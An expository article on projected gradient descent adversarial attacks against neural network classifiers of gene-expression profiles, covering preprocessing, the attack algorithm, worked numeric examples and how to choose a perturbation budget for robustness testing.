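# Projected gradient descent attacks on neural network classifiers of gene-expression data

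## Gene-expression classifiers and adversarial examples

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an algorithm that searches for a small change to an input that makes a neural network misclassify it. Researchers developed it on images, but it works on any numerical input, including expression profiles, which list the measured activity levels of thousands of genes in one cell or piece of tissue. Neural networks trained on these profiles predict a cell's type or the kind of cancer in a tumour sample. Running PGD against such a network estimates how much a profile must change to alter the prediction.

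### What the table holds

A cell expresses a gene by copying it into messenger RNA (mRNA), which usually serves as the template for a protein. RNA sequencing counts these copies. The results form a table with one row per expression profile and one column per gene, and each entry begins as a count. *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis* (Luecken and Theis, 2019) explains that in single-cell work, a count represents an mRNA molecule that was successfully captured, converted to DNA and sequenced. Many molecules fail at one of these steps, so two identical cells can give different totals.

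Bulk sequencing measures average gene expression across a mixture of millions of cells. Single-cell sequencing labels each cell's molecules with a barcode, which gives one profile per cell but far fewer molecules per profile. *Evaluation of zero counts to better understand the discrepancies* (Zyla, Papiez and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual share of zeros at 10 to 40% in bulk data and at up to 90% for some single cells. A zero can mean that the gene was silent or that the method failed to detect its expression. Analysts often call both cases "dropout", but *Eleven grand challenges in single-cell data science* advises against this because it hides the difference.

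The pan-cancer table from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large cancer genomics programme, is an example of bulk gene-expression data. *Studying Limits of Explainability by Integrated Gradients for Gene Expression Models* (Bontonou, Haget and colleagues, 2023) uses a version with 9,680 samples, 16,335 genes and 33 cancer types, with between 36 and 1,095 samples per type. The data are highly redundant. For a logistic regression (a classifier with no hidden layer), about 49 genes were enough to preserve a typical prediction, but damaging one required removing about 817 of the most important genes. Any 800 genes picked at random gave good accuracy, even when the genes ranked as important were excluded.

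### From counts to classifier input

Classifiers rarely receive raw counts. Preprocessing usually starts by correcting for sequencing depth, the total number of counts in a cell, by dividing each of the cell's counts by a size factor proportional to that total. The size factors range from 0.17 to 4.1 in the example mouse-brain dataset in Bioconductor's *Chapter 2 Normalization*, part of an online guide to single-cell analysis. A common variant rescales every cell to 10,000 counts. Both methods assume that cells differ in total only for uninteresting reasons, which is not strictly true. They also make the genes' values interdependent, because a strong rise in one gene increases the cell's total and so lowers the normalised value of every other gene.

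The next step is to add a small constant (the pseudo-count, usually 1), so that zeros have a defined logarithm, and then take the logarithm. On the log scale, a difference between two values approximates a fold change, which usually interests biologists more than an absolute difference. The pseudo-count shrinks fold changes among weakly expressed genes. In an example from Bioconductor, a doubling from 1 to 2 becomes a difference of 0.58 on the log2 scale, while a doubling from 10 to 20 becomes 0.93. Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber (2023), in *Comparison of transformations for single-cell RNA-seq data*, found that the plain logarithm followed by principal-component analysis did as well as or better than more elaborate transformations.

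Single-cell analysts then usually keep only the genes that vary most between cells. *Adversarial training improves model interpretability in single-cell RNA-seq analysis* (Sadria, Layton and Bader, 2023) kept the top 2,500, and other pipelines keep 2,000. The TCGA study kept all 16,335 of its genes.

The last step puts the genes on a common scale. Standardisation subtracts each gene's mean across the dataset and divides by its standard deviation, giving every gene a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Min-max scaling instead maps values onto a fixed range. *Cellular State Transformations using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), an early study of perturbed tissue profiles, used the range from 0 to 1. *Impact of Data Preprocessing on Integrative Matrix Factorization of Single Cell Data* notes that authors often use "scaling", "centering" and "standardization" interchangeably, although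 the operations differ.

Suppose a cell has 5,000 counts, 3 of them from one gene. Rescaling the total to 10,000 turns the 3 into 6, and the natural logarithm of 1 + 6 is 1.95. If the gene's log-transformed values have mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.7 across the dataset, standardisation turns 1.95 into 1.5, which is the classifier's input. A count of zero would become −1.3, and an input of 0 means "average for this gene". PGD normally perturbs these standardised values, so its perturbation budget is measured in standard deviations.

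### The neural classifier and its input gradient

The simplest neural network for such a table is a multilayer perceptron (MLP). It multiplies the profile x by a matrix of weights W, adds a constant to each result, and passes the sums through a nonlinear function φ to give the activations of a layer of hidden units. One common choice of φ, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. A second matrix V turns the hidden activations into the logits z, one score per class.

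Such networks can be small. Bontonou and colleagues used a single hidden layer of 20 units on the TCGA table and reached a balanced accuracy (the share of samples classified correctly within each cancer type, averaged over the types) of 94.7%, compared with 93.2% for logistic regression. Even so, the network's first layer alone has 326,700 weights, fitted to fewer than 6,000 training samples. Fievet, Broséus and colleagues (2025) built a cell-type MLP with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units for *adverSCarial*, a software package for attacking single-cell classifiers.

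The softmax function converts logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class. The loss is 0.41 if the true class is the first and 2.41 if it is the third. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss across the training profiles.

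An attack differentiates the same loss with respect to something else. It holds the weights fixed and asks how the loss responds to the profile. For a network with one hidden layer, the chain rule gives for gene i

∂L/∂xᵢ = Σₖ (pₖ − tₖ) Σₘ Vₖₘ φ′(aₘ) Wₘᵢ

where tₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and aₘ is the summed input to hidden unit m. Read from right to left, the formula follows gene i into each hidden unit, from there into each logit, and from each logit into the loss. Software computes all the entries in one backward pass, so the gradient for 16,335 genes costs about as much as a single training step on that profile.

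The result is a list with one number for each gene in the profile. Slightly raising a gene with a positive entry, or lowering one with a negative entry, makes the true class less probable. The size of the entry is the rate at which the loss changes. If a gene's entry is −0.05, lowering that gene by 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.005. This estimate holds only near the current profile because p and φ′ change as the genes move, so PGD recomputes the gradient after every step.

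### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input changed, within stated limits, so that the classifier misclassifies it. The perturbation δ is the difference between the altered expression profile and the original. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it predicts a particular class, such as healthy tissue.

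A norm measures how large δ is, and the choice of norm matters a good deal when there are thousands of genes. The table compares two perturbations of a TCGA profile, one that adds 0.1 to every gene and one that adds 5 to a single gene.

| Norm | What it measures | 0.1 on all 16,335 genes | 5 on one gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Largest change to any gene | 0.1 | 5 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | 12.8 | 5 |
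| ℓ1 | Sum of absolute changes | 1,633.5 | 5 |
| ℓ0 | Number of genes changed | 16,335 | 1 |

The first perturbation is fifty times smaller than the second in the ℓ∞ norm but more than three hundred times larger in the ℓ1 norm.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why small changes to many inputs can greatly change a classifier's output. A linear score is the sum of each gene's expression value times its weight. An attacker who can change each value by at most ε changes the score most by moving every value by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then changes by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of genes. With ε = 0.1, m = 0.01 and n = 16,335, the change is about 16. A gap of 16 between two logits corresponds to odds of roughly nine million to one.

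Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights are all about equal in size, the typical shift is ε·m·√n, or 0.13. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the common designs are close enough to linear for the argument to apply, and the success of their attack on several kinds of network supports this. The redundancy of expression data therefore probably protects a classifier less than it appears to. It guards a prediction against the loss of a few genes, but not necessarily against a slight, coordinated shift in all of them.

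Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the limit on δ for photographs as a stand-in for perceptual similarity. A person looking at the altered picture still sees the same object. With expression data, nobody can tell by looking at 16,335 numbers that they still describe a kidney tumour, so the analyst has to justify the assumption that the perturbation does not change the true label.

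### White-box and black-box access

In a white-box attack, the attacker can compute the model's gradients, which in practice requires having the trained network. Standard PGD is a white-box attack. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) treats the white-box setting as the worst case, an upper bound on the harm that less informed attackers could do. It also describes a "gray-box" attacker, who knows the input features and the kind of model but not its trained weights.

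A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) separates attacks that use the model's scores from attacks that use only its final decision. It also describes transfer attacks, in which the attacker trains a substitute network, runs a white-box attack on it, and tries the results on the real target. Biggio and Roli note that even a black-box attacker knows what task the classifier performs, and hence roughly what data went into it. For a cell-type classifier, the attacker would learn much of the rest from public reference datasets.

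### Reasons for testing a classifier this way

Security is the obvious reason to study these attacks. A profile reaches the classifier as a file of numbers, which a person with write access could edit. On its own, this is a fairly weak reason, since someone who can alter the file inside a hospital can often alter the diagnosis in the report too. It is stronger when a laboratory sends profiles to an outside service and stands to gain from a particular answer.

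Technical error affects many more profiles than sabotage is likely to. Sequencing depth varies, and RNA from burst cells leaks into the profiles of others. Single-cell measurements are also coarse. In the cell with 5,000 counts, detecting one more molecule moves a silent gene from 0 to 1.1 on the natural-log scale. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a sensible classifier should ignore any change smaller than the precision of its inputs, and for single-cell data that precision is poor. Ordinary errors do not line up with a network's gradient, so they should do less harm than a PGD perturbation of the same size. Withstanding the attack at some budget is therefore good evidence that a classifier will withstand technical error within the same budget. It is not proof, because, as Mądry and colleagues caution, no one can be certain that a given attack has found the most damaging change.

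A classifier may also be accurate for the wrong reasons. Because 800 random genes are enough to tell 33 cancers apart, high accuracy is weak evidence that a network depends on genes with any role in the disease. The input gradient and the finished perturbation both show which genes the prediction is sensitive to. Sadria and colleagues report that training a network to resist attacks also tended to make the genes it relied on more relevant. Lists of influential genes still need careful interpretation, because correlated genes can substitute for one another, so a biologically irrelevant gene may be listed only because it tracks a relevant one.

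### From spam filters to PGD

The first adversarial examples were spam emails that, according to Biggio and Roli, researchers got past a linear filter in 2004 by changing a few well-chosen words. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) followed the gradient of a malware detector and projected the altered input back whenever it exceeded a maximum distance, which is the core of projected gradient descent (PGD). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, produced the first adversarial images for deep networks with a slow general-purpose optimiser. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues instead used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples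 in the Physical World*, split that step into many small ones and clipped the image back into the allowed range after each. Mądry and colleagues recognised this iterated method as PGD, restarted it from many random points, and argued that other attacks using only gradients were unlikely to do much better. Sadria and colleagues applied both FGSM and PGD to single-cell classifiers in 2023.

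## How PGD works, step by step

PGD starts from a profile that the classifier gets right and looks for the perturbation that raises the cross-entropy loss most without exceeding the budget. The problem is to

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where x is the original expression profile, y its true class, δ the perturbation and L the loss. The condition on δ lets every gene move by at most ε in either direction. The allowed perturbations form a box centred on the original profile, with one dimension per gene.

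An attacker wants the classifier to predict a wrong class, but the predicted class changes in jumps and so gives no useful gradient. The attacker therefore raises the loss, which changes continuously.

Searching the whole box is infeasible for a network of realistic size. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) call the exact check computationally intractable in general, which is why an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists for that profile, but a failed attack may have missed one.

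### The update

PGD approaches the problem with many small moves. Each iteration applies the same formula:

δ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π[ δ⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ]

- δ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the perturbation after t iterations.
- ∇L(x + δ⁽ᵗ⁾, y) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the profile, taken at the altered profile. It has one entry per gene.
- sign turns each entry into +1, −1 or 0.
- α is the step size, the distance each gene moves in one iteration.
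- Π is the projection, which returns a perturbation that has left the box to the nearest point inside it.

The attack is called "descent" even though the formula increases the loss. Projected gradient descent is a standard method for minimising a function within a constraint, and increasing L is the same as decreasing −L, so Mądry and colleagues described the attack as PGD on the negative loss. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) notes that the name remains common even though the sign is that of an ascent. Other papers write the problem itself as a minimisation, including *Indicators of Attack Failure* by Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), which uses a loss that falls as the attack nears success. Anyone who combines a loss from one source with an update from another should check the sign, because the wrong one makes the classifier more certain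 of the right answer.

### What happens in one run

**Start.** The simplest starting point is the original profile, δ = 0. Mądry and colleagues instead drew a random point from the box. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a library of attacks and defences, uses the name "basic iterative method" for ℓ∞ PGD without a random start. A random start rarely does much damage by itself, but it lets the attacker repeat the search from several places and keep the best result.

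**Gradient.** The software computes the gradient at the current altered profile. The label y stays fixed even after the predicted class changes, so later iterations keep pushing the profile away from its true class.

**Sign.** To first order, moving gene i by vᵢ raises the loss by gᵢvᵢ, where gᵢ is that gene's entry in the gradient. If no gene may move by more than α, the loss rises most when each gene moves by +α where gᵢ is positive and −α where it is negative. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) calls this the steepest step for the ℓ∞ norm. It also gives a practical reason to avoid the raw gradient, which is typically too small at the original inputs for efficient progress.

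Because each ℓ∞ step uses only the sign of the gradient, a gene whose gradient entry is 0.000001 moves as far as one whose entry is 0.05. Most genes therefore tend to end up at or near the perturbation limit, whether or not they matter much to the classifier. The direction of each change is informative, but ranking the genes by importance requires the gradient entries.

**Projection.** Repeated steps can push a gene's perturbation past its limit. Maini and colleagues define projection as finding the allowed perturbation closest in Euclidean distance, which for a box means treating each gene separately. Entries above ε become ε, entries below −ε become −ε, and the rest stay as they are. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.03, a perturbation that increases at every step goes to 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09, then to 0.12, which the projection cuts back to 0.1. Extra limits, such as a ban on negative counts, shrink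 the allowed set, and the projection must enforce them too.

The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
input: profile x, true class y, budget ε, step size α, iterations T

δ ← 0, or a random point with every entry between −ε and ε
best ← δ
repeat T times:
    g ← gradient of L(x + δ, y) with respect to the profile
    δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
    δ ← clip every entry of δ to [−ε, ε]
    if δ is better than best:
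        best ← δ
return x + best
```

**Choice of the best iterate.** The loss can fall after an update, so the last perturbation may not be the best. The perturbation with the highest loss may not be the best either, because a correct answer can have a higher loss than a wrong one. Suppose a three-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.30 each. The answer is right and the loss is 0.92. With another perturbation, the probabilities are 0.45 for the true class, 0.50 for a second class and 0.05 for the third. The answer is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. A sensible rule is to prefer any perturbation that causes an error over any that does not, and to choose the one with the higher loss when both or neither cause an error. This adds little computation, since each iteration's forward pass already gives the class and loss for the previous perturbation. Only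 the last perturbation needs an extra pass.

Common software has not always followed such a rule. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in the four most-used Python attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Torchattacks) returned the last iterate even when it failed and an earlier one had succeeded. They call this a "silent success". Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in many of the attack implementations they compared in *AttackBench*, and avoided it by wrapping the classifier in code that records the best adversarial example seen during the run.

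**Stopping.** Basic PGD runs all T iterations. An analyst who only needs to know whether an adversarial example exists can stop at the first error, which saves a great deal of computation. When Doldo and colleagues attacked an ordinary image network with α = ε/4, the attack took a median of only three iterations to cause an error. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a similar check at every step of every restart.

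Unsuccessful runs take the most computation because they use all T iterations, and many of them end up in a loop. If PGD uses a fixed step size, no randomness after the start and no information from earlier steps, it must repeat itself once it returns to a perturbation it has already visited, so it can safely stop there. This rule cut the total number of iterations by about 90% on four of the five ImageNet (large photograph collection) networks that Doldo and colleagues tested, but by less than 2% on two of their other networks. It did not change the measured robust accuracy of any network.

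### FGSM as the one-step case

Setting δ = 0 at the start, α = ε and T = 1 turns PGD into the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The projection has nothing to do, because a single step of size ε cannot leave the box.

For logistic regression with two classes, one step is enough. The gradient has the same signs everywhere, so more steps would end at the same corner of the box. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact in this case. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate of a model trained to classify handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

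A neural network's gradient changes as its input changes, so a single gradient step can miss many misclassifications that repeated steps would find. Mądry and colleagues measured the difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, allowing each pixel to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Their smaller network classified 92.7% of the unaltered test images correctly. FGSM reduced this to 27.5%, and seven iterations of PGD reduced it to 1.2%. A copy of the network trained on FGSM examples scored 90.9% against FGSM but 0.0% against PGD, so it would have seemed highly robust if tested with FGSM alone.

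### A two-gene example

A made-up classifier shows how one large step can fail where several small ones succeed. It reads two standardised genes, x₁ and x₂, and chooses between two classes. Its margin m is the logit of the true class minus the logit of the other, so the classifier is right as long as m is positive:

m = 0.5 + 2·relu(x₁ + 0.45) + 2·relu(−x₁ − 0.4) + x₂

relu(a) equals a when a is positive and 0 otherwise. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), so raising the loss means lowering m. The original profile is (0, 0), where m = 1.4, and the budget is ε = 1.

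At the start, m has a slope of 2 in x₁ and 1 in x₂, so the attack should lower both genes. FGSM lowers each by the full budget and lands on (−1, −1), where m is 0.7, so the attack fails. If the slopes had stayed the same, m would have dropped by 3, to −1.6, but once x₁ falls below −0.45, lowering it further raises m. A shorter step would not have helped, because m never falls below 0.15 on the line from (0, 0) to (−1, −1), so the attack has to change direction on the way.

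PGD with α = 0.25 does so:

| Iteration | x₁ | x₂ | Margin m | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.22 |
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 3 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.74 |

After iteration 2, x₁ has passed the turning point and its gradient has changed sign, so PGD raises x₁ again while it continues to lower x₂. At iteration 4, the margin becomes negative and the classifier misclassifies the profile.

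At iteration 5, the step would take x₂ to −1.25, but the projection keeps it at −1. x₁ returns to −0.25, which raises m to −0.1. PGD then alternates forever between the last two rows of the table, in the kind of two-point cycle that Doldo and colleagues describe. It never reaches the worst margin in the box, −0.4, which requires x₁ to be between −0.45 and −0.4. Because x₁ starts at zero and moves in steps of 0.25, it always skips that range.

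In this run, even the last iterate fools the classifier. With a budget of 0.8, it might not, because from iteration 4 onward PGD would alternate between m = −0.1 after even-numbered iterations and m = 0.1 after odd-numbered ones. Software that returned the last iterate would report a success after 40 iterations and a failure after 41.

### Other norms and targeted attacks

Under an ℓ2 budget, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, and the steepest step changes accordingly. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) gives it as the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length. The step becomes

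δ ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂

so each gene moves in proportion to its gradient entry. The projection, which *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) writes as

δ ← min(1, ε / ‖δ‖₂) · δ

shrinks the whole perturbation by one common factor if it is too long, and otherwise leaves it alone. The values of α and ε now refer to lengths, so they are not comparable with ℓ∞ settings. Among 2,500 genes, an ℓ2 step of length 0.25 moves a typical gene by only about 0.005.

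In the two-gene example, again with ε = 1 and α = 0.25, the first ℓ2 step goes to (−0.22, −0.11) because the slope in x₁ is twice the slope in x₂. The second step reaches x₁ ≈ −0.45, just inside the strip where x₁ no longer affects the margin. The next three steps therefore change only x₂, and the margin turns negative at the fourth step. The fifth step produces a perturbation of length 1.07, so projection multiplies both entries by 0.93, which gives (−0.42, −0.91) and a margin of −0.31.

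For the ℓ1 norm, *Multiple Perturbation Attack* shows that the steepest step changes only the gene with the largest gradient entry. An attack that uses this step therefore needs many iterations to change many genes.

A targeted attack replaces the true class y in the loss with a chosen class c and reverses the direction of the step:

δ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π[ δ⁽ᵗ⁾ − α · sign(∇L(x + δ⁽ᵗ⁾, c)) ]

Lowering the loss for c makes c more probable. With just two classes, the targeted and untargeted versions make identical moves.

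Targeted and untargeted attacks can behave very differently when there are many classes. Kurakin and colleagues introduced a version that targets the class the network considers least likely for the original image, because untargeted attacks on ImageNet can produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. Cell-type classifiers probably have the same problem. An untargeted attack that changes the predicted label from one T-cell subtype to a neighbouring one is less alarming than a targeted attack that changes it from T cell to neuron.

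### Why many genes make small changes effective

The two-gene example needed a budget of one standard deviation or slightly less. With thousands of genes, much smaller budgets can be enough because, as Goodfellow and colleagues explained, many small changes add up in a linear score. Giving each gene its own weight also shows how the attacker's advantage over random noise depends on the spread of the weights.

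Let the score of the true class relative to a rival be s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. The attacker does most damage by setting every δᵢ to −ε · sign(wᵢ), which lowers the score by

ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, derive the same quantity.

If the signs are random instead, the variances of the independent terms add up to ε²(w₁² + … + wₙ²), so the standard deviation of the change is ε‖w‖₂. The change from the attack is therefore ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂ times the typical change from random noise of the same size.

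If 2,500 genes all have weights of the same size w, then ‖w‖₁ = 2,500w and ‖w‖₂ = √2,500 · w = 50w, so the factor ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is 50.

A coordinated attack has the largest advantage over noise when all the weights are equal. If the weights instead follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the factor for 2,500 genes is about 40. If only 100 of the genes have nonzero weights, the factor is at most 10, and if the score depends on a single marker gene, it is 1. A coordinated attack therefore has less advantage over noise against a classifier that relies on few genes, although a large error in one of those genes can do that classifier more harm.

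It is less clear how far the argument applies to neural networks. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions and bends at the borders between them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether an input and its FGSM example lie in the same region, as the simplest version of the linear explanation requires. They did not, and the network had significantly more bends along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The formula ε‖w‖₁ can therefore badly misestimate the size of the effect, as in the two-gene example. Aligning the perturbation with the gradient still helps the attacker, and PGD depends less on linearity than FGSM does because it uses each gradient only over a distance of α before recomputing it.

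### How close PGD comes to the worst case

Following the gradient uphill leads at best to a local maximum, a point where no small allowed move raises the loss. A network's loss can have many of these, and the one PGD finds might be much lower than the highest.

Mądry and colleagues tested this in 2017 with five images from CIFAR-10 and five from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each image, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the box and ran it until the loss levelled off. The final losses for a given image fell in a narrow range, with no extreme outliers. This held for both ordinary networks and networks trained to resist attacks.

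The runs found different maxima. The distances between these maxima were about what one would expect for random points in the box, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another. Many different perturbations therefore seem to do roughly equal damage. This is the basis for their conjecture that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better than PGD.

This is encouraging, but agreement among PGD runs cannot show that they found the worst case. All 100,000 could miss a small, isolated region with a much higher loss, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledged. Ten images are also a small sample.

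When the final losses for an input are similar but cluster around the level at which the predicted class changes, a few starts will succeed where most fail. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) gives a possible example. Raising the number of steps to 100 without restarts lowered one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. With 100 steps and 1,000 random restarts, accuracy fell to 52.9%, but this figure comes from a subset of 1,000 test images, so part of the drop may be due to the sample. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, by contrast, going from 5 restarts to as many as 20 lowered robust accuracy by only about 0.2%.

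Later attacks did somewhat better on the networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined two improved forms of PGD with two other methods. This reduced the robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and that of the MNIST network from 89.62% to 88.50%. The original estimates were therefore too high by one to three percentage points, a modest error for a single method. On MNIST, the most effective single method was a black-box random search that uses no gradients. Adversarial examples thus existed where PGD had found none, although this does not contradict the 2017 conjecture, which was only about gradient-based attacks.

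All these results come from images, and expression profiles may behave differently. A small version of the restart experiment takes little compute on any expression classifier whose gradients are available. Mądry and colleagues plotted individual runs from 20 random starts per image, and running PGD from the same number of starts on a handful of profiles would show whether the final losses cluster. If they scatter widely, a single run is likely to underestimate how vulnerable the classifier is.

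## Choosing the perturbation budget for expression data

PGD searches only within the budget ε that the analyst sets, so its results mean little unless readers know how large a biological change ε allows. Expression data have no standard budget like the 8/255 that researchers often use for photographs. The same ε can allow a trivial change in one study and a drastic one in another.

### From ε to a fold change

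The budget takes the units of the data that the classifier reads, which for standardised log data means standard deviations. If a gene's standard deviation is σ in natural-log units, the largest allowed shift multiplies or divides its expression by

exp(ε · σ)

When σ is in natural-log units, a budget of ε = 1 allows a 1.11-fold change for a gene with σ = 0.1, a 1.65-fold change for one with σ = 0.5, and a 2.72-fold change for one with σ = 1. A single ε therefore allows different fold changes for different genes. If σ = 0.5 is in log2 units instead, the same budget allows a 1.41-fold change.

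Strictly, the fold change applies to expression plus the pseudo-count. The cell from the first section has 5,000 counts, 3 of them from a gene with σ = 0.7. A budget of 1 lets the attack raise those 3 counts to about 6.6 or lower them to about 1.2. For rarely detected genes, the budget may be too small to add even one molecule. If 1% of such cells contain one molecule of a gene and the rest contain none, the gene's σ is about 0.11, and adding one molecule to a cell with none changes the gene's value by ten standard deviations. A budget of 1 therefore rules out the smallest change a sequencer could record in that gene, but permits fractional changes that no sequencer could produce.

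Min-max scaling ties ε to each gene's range instead. In *FIMBA*, Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi (2024) scaled their data to run from −1 to 1, so their budget of 0.5 is a quarter of each gene's range. On data scaled from 0 to 1, the same budget would be half the range. In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) adapted PGD to tables with mixed data types and set the budget at one thirtieth of each feature's range. A gene's range depends only on its lowest and highest values in the dataset, so one outlier that doubles the range also doubles the change the attack may make to that gene.

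Converting ε back to raw units makes a perturbation budget easier to judge. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) does this for internet traffic, where 5% of the range is several thousand bytes for some features. It treats budgets of 30 to 50% of the range as a way to explore the upper bound, not as realistic attacks. The equivalent for expression data would be to list the fold change and the change in counts that ε allows for a few familiar genes.

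### How far the whole profile moves

A change that looks modest for each gene can be very large for the profile as a whole. If the attack moves each of d genes by ε, the Euclidean length of the perturbation is

‖δ‖₂ = √(ε² + … + ε²) = ε√d

PGD usually comes close to this length, because its sign steps push most genes to the limit.

The distance between two cells drawn at random makes a useful comparison. Each standardised gene has variance 1, so the difference between two independent values has variance 2. Adding up d genes gives an average squared distance of 2d, and so a typical distance of √(2d). Correlation between genes makes the distances more variable but leaves the average square unchanged. The perturbation is therefore

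ε√d / √(2d) = ε / √2

times as long as the distance between two random cells. The number of genes cancels out, so selecting fewer genes does not change the ratio.

Sadria and colleagues chose budgets of 1 to 1.2 for a simulated dataset with 1,200 genes. If the "scaled" data in their description have a standard deviation of 1, two random cells lie about 49 apart, and the perturbation at ε = 1.2 has length 41.6, or 85% of that distance. Yet it changes a gene with σ = 0.5 by only 1.8-fold. Cells of the same type lie closer together. If cell type accounted for 30% of each gene's variance, two cells of one type would be about 41 apart, slightly less than the length of the perturbation.

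The perturbation's length alone does not show that the cell has turned into another type, because the perturbation may point away from every real cell. If it is at right angles to the cell's deviation from the average profile, the cell's distance from that average increases from a typical 34.6 to 54.1, which would make it an outlier. Its original label is then doubtful, even if no other label fits better.

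### The missing observer

With images, a person can say when a change becomes visible. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, used PGD to attack three pieces of a kidney-tumour slide at 50 strengths between 0 and 0.5. A doctor who did not know the strengths judged whether each image contained noise. The detection threshold was 0.19 for attacks on one network and 0.13 for attacks on another. The doctor's judgement did not depend on whether the attack had fooled the classifier. The main PGD experiments used budgets of 0.0015 or less, roughly a hundredth of those thresholds. The thresholds are rough because they come from one doctor and three images, but a hundredfold margin leaves plenty of room for error.

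Nothing comparable exists for expression profiles, which Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi call impractical to inspect visually. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) points out that people spot changes in an ordinary table, such as a patient's diabetes record, more readily than changes in an image. That holds only for a record with a handful of entries. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) argues that imperceptibility may not matter for tables at all, and limits the attacker's total cost instead. This works well for fraud, where changing each feature has a price, but less well for a file of expression values, where editing one gene takes about as much effort as editing any other. The idea that a decrease can have a different cost from an increase does carry over. Sequencing often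 misses molecules that are present, so an analyst could reasonably allow larger decreases than increases.

Without an observer, the analyst needs some other fact about the data to set ε, and that fact should not depend on how the classifier behaves.

### Replicate noise

Technical replicates are repeat measurements of the same RNA. A classifier should give them the same label, so the variation between them is a natural starting point for a budget. *Gene dispersion is the key determinant of the read count bias* models this variation as Poisson noise, whose variance equals its mean, and adds a second term for samples from different individuals. Law, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *voom*, a method for analysing bulk RNA-sequencing counts, express the same idea through the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

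CV² ≈ 1/λ + φ

λ is the expected count, and φ measures the variation that deeper sequencing does not remove. They also show that the standard deviation of log expression roughly equals the CV, so dividing the CV by σ converts the noise into the units of ε.

The *edgeR User’s Guide*, the manual of a widely used program for comparing expression between groups, gives typical values of √φ for well-controlled experiments: 0.01 for technical replicates, 0.1 for genetically identical model organisms and 0.4 for human data. For a gene with σ = 0.5, the formula gives these noise levels in standardised units:

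| Expected count | Technical replicates | Identical organisms | Human samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The top row is the least exact because converting CV to log units assumes a small CV. The pattern agrees with *Statistical models for RNA-seq data derived from a two-condition 48-replicate experiment*, in which Poisson noise described the variation at low counts and extra variation appeared above about 10 counts per gene.

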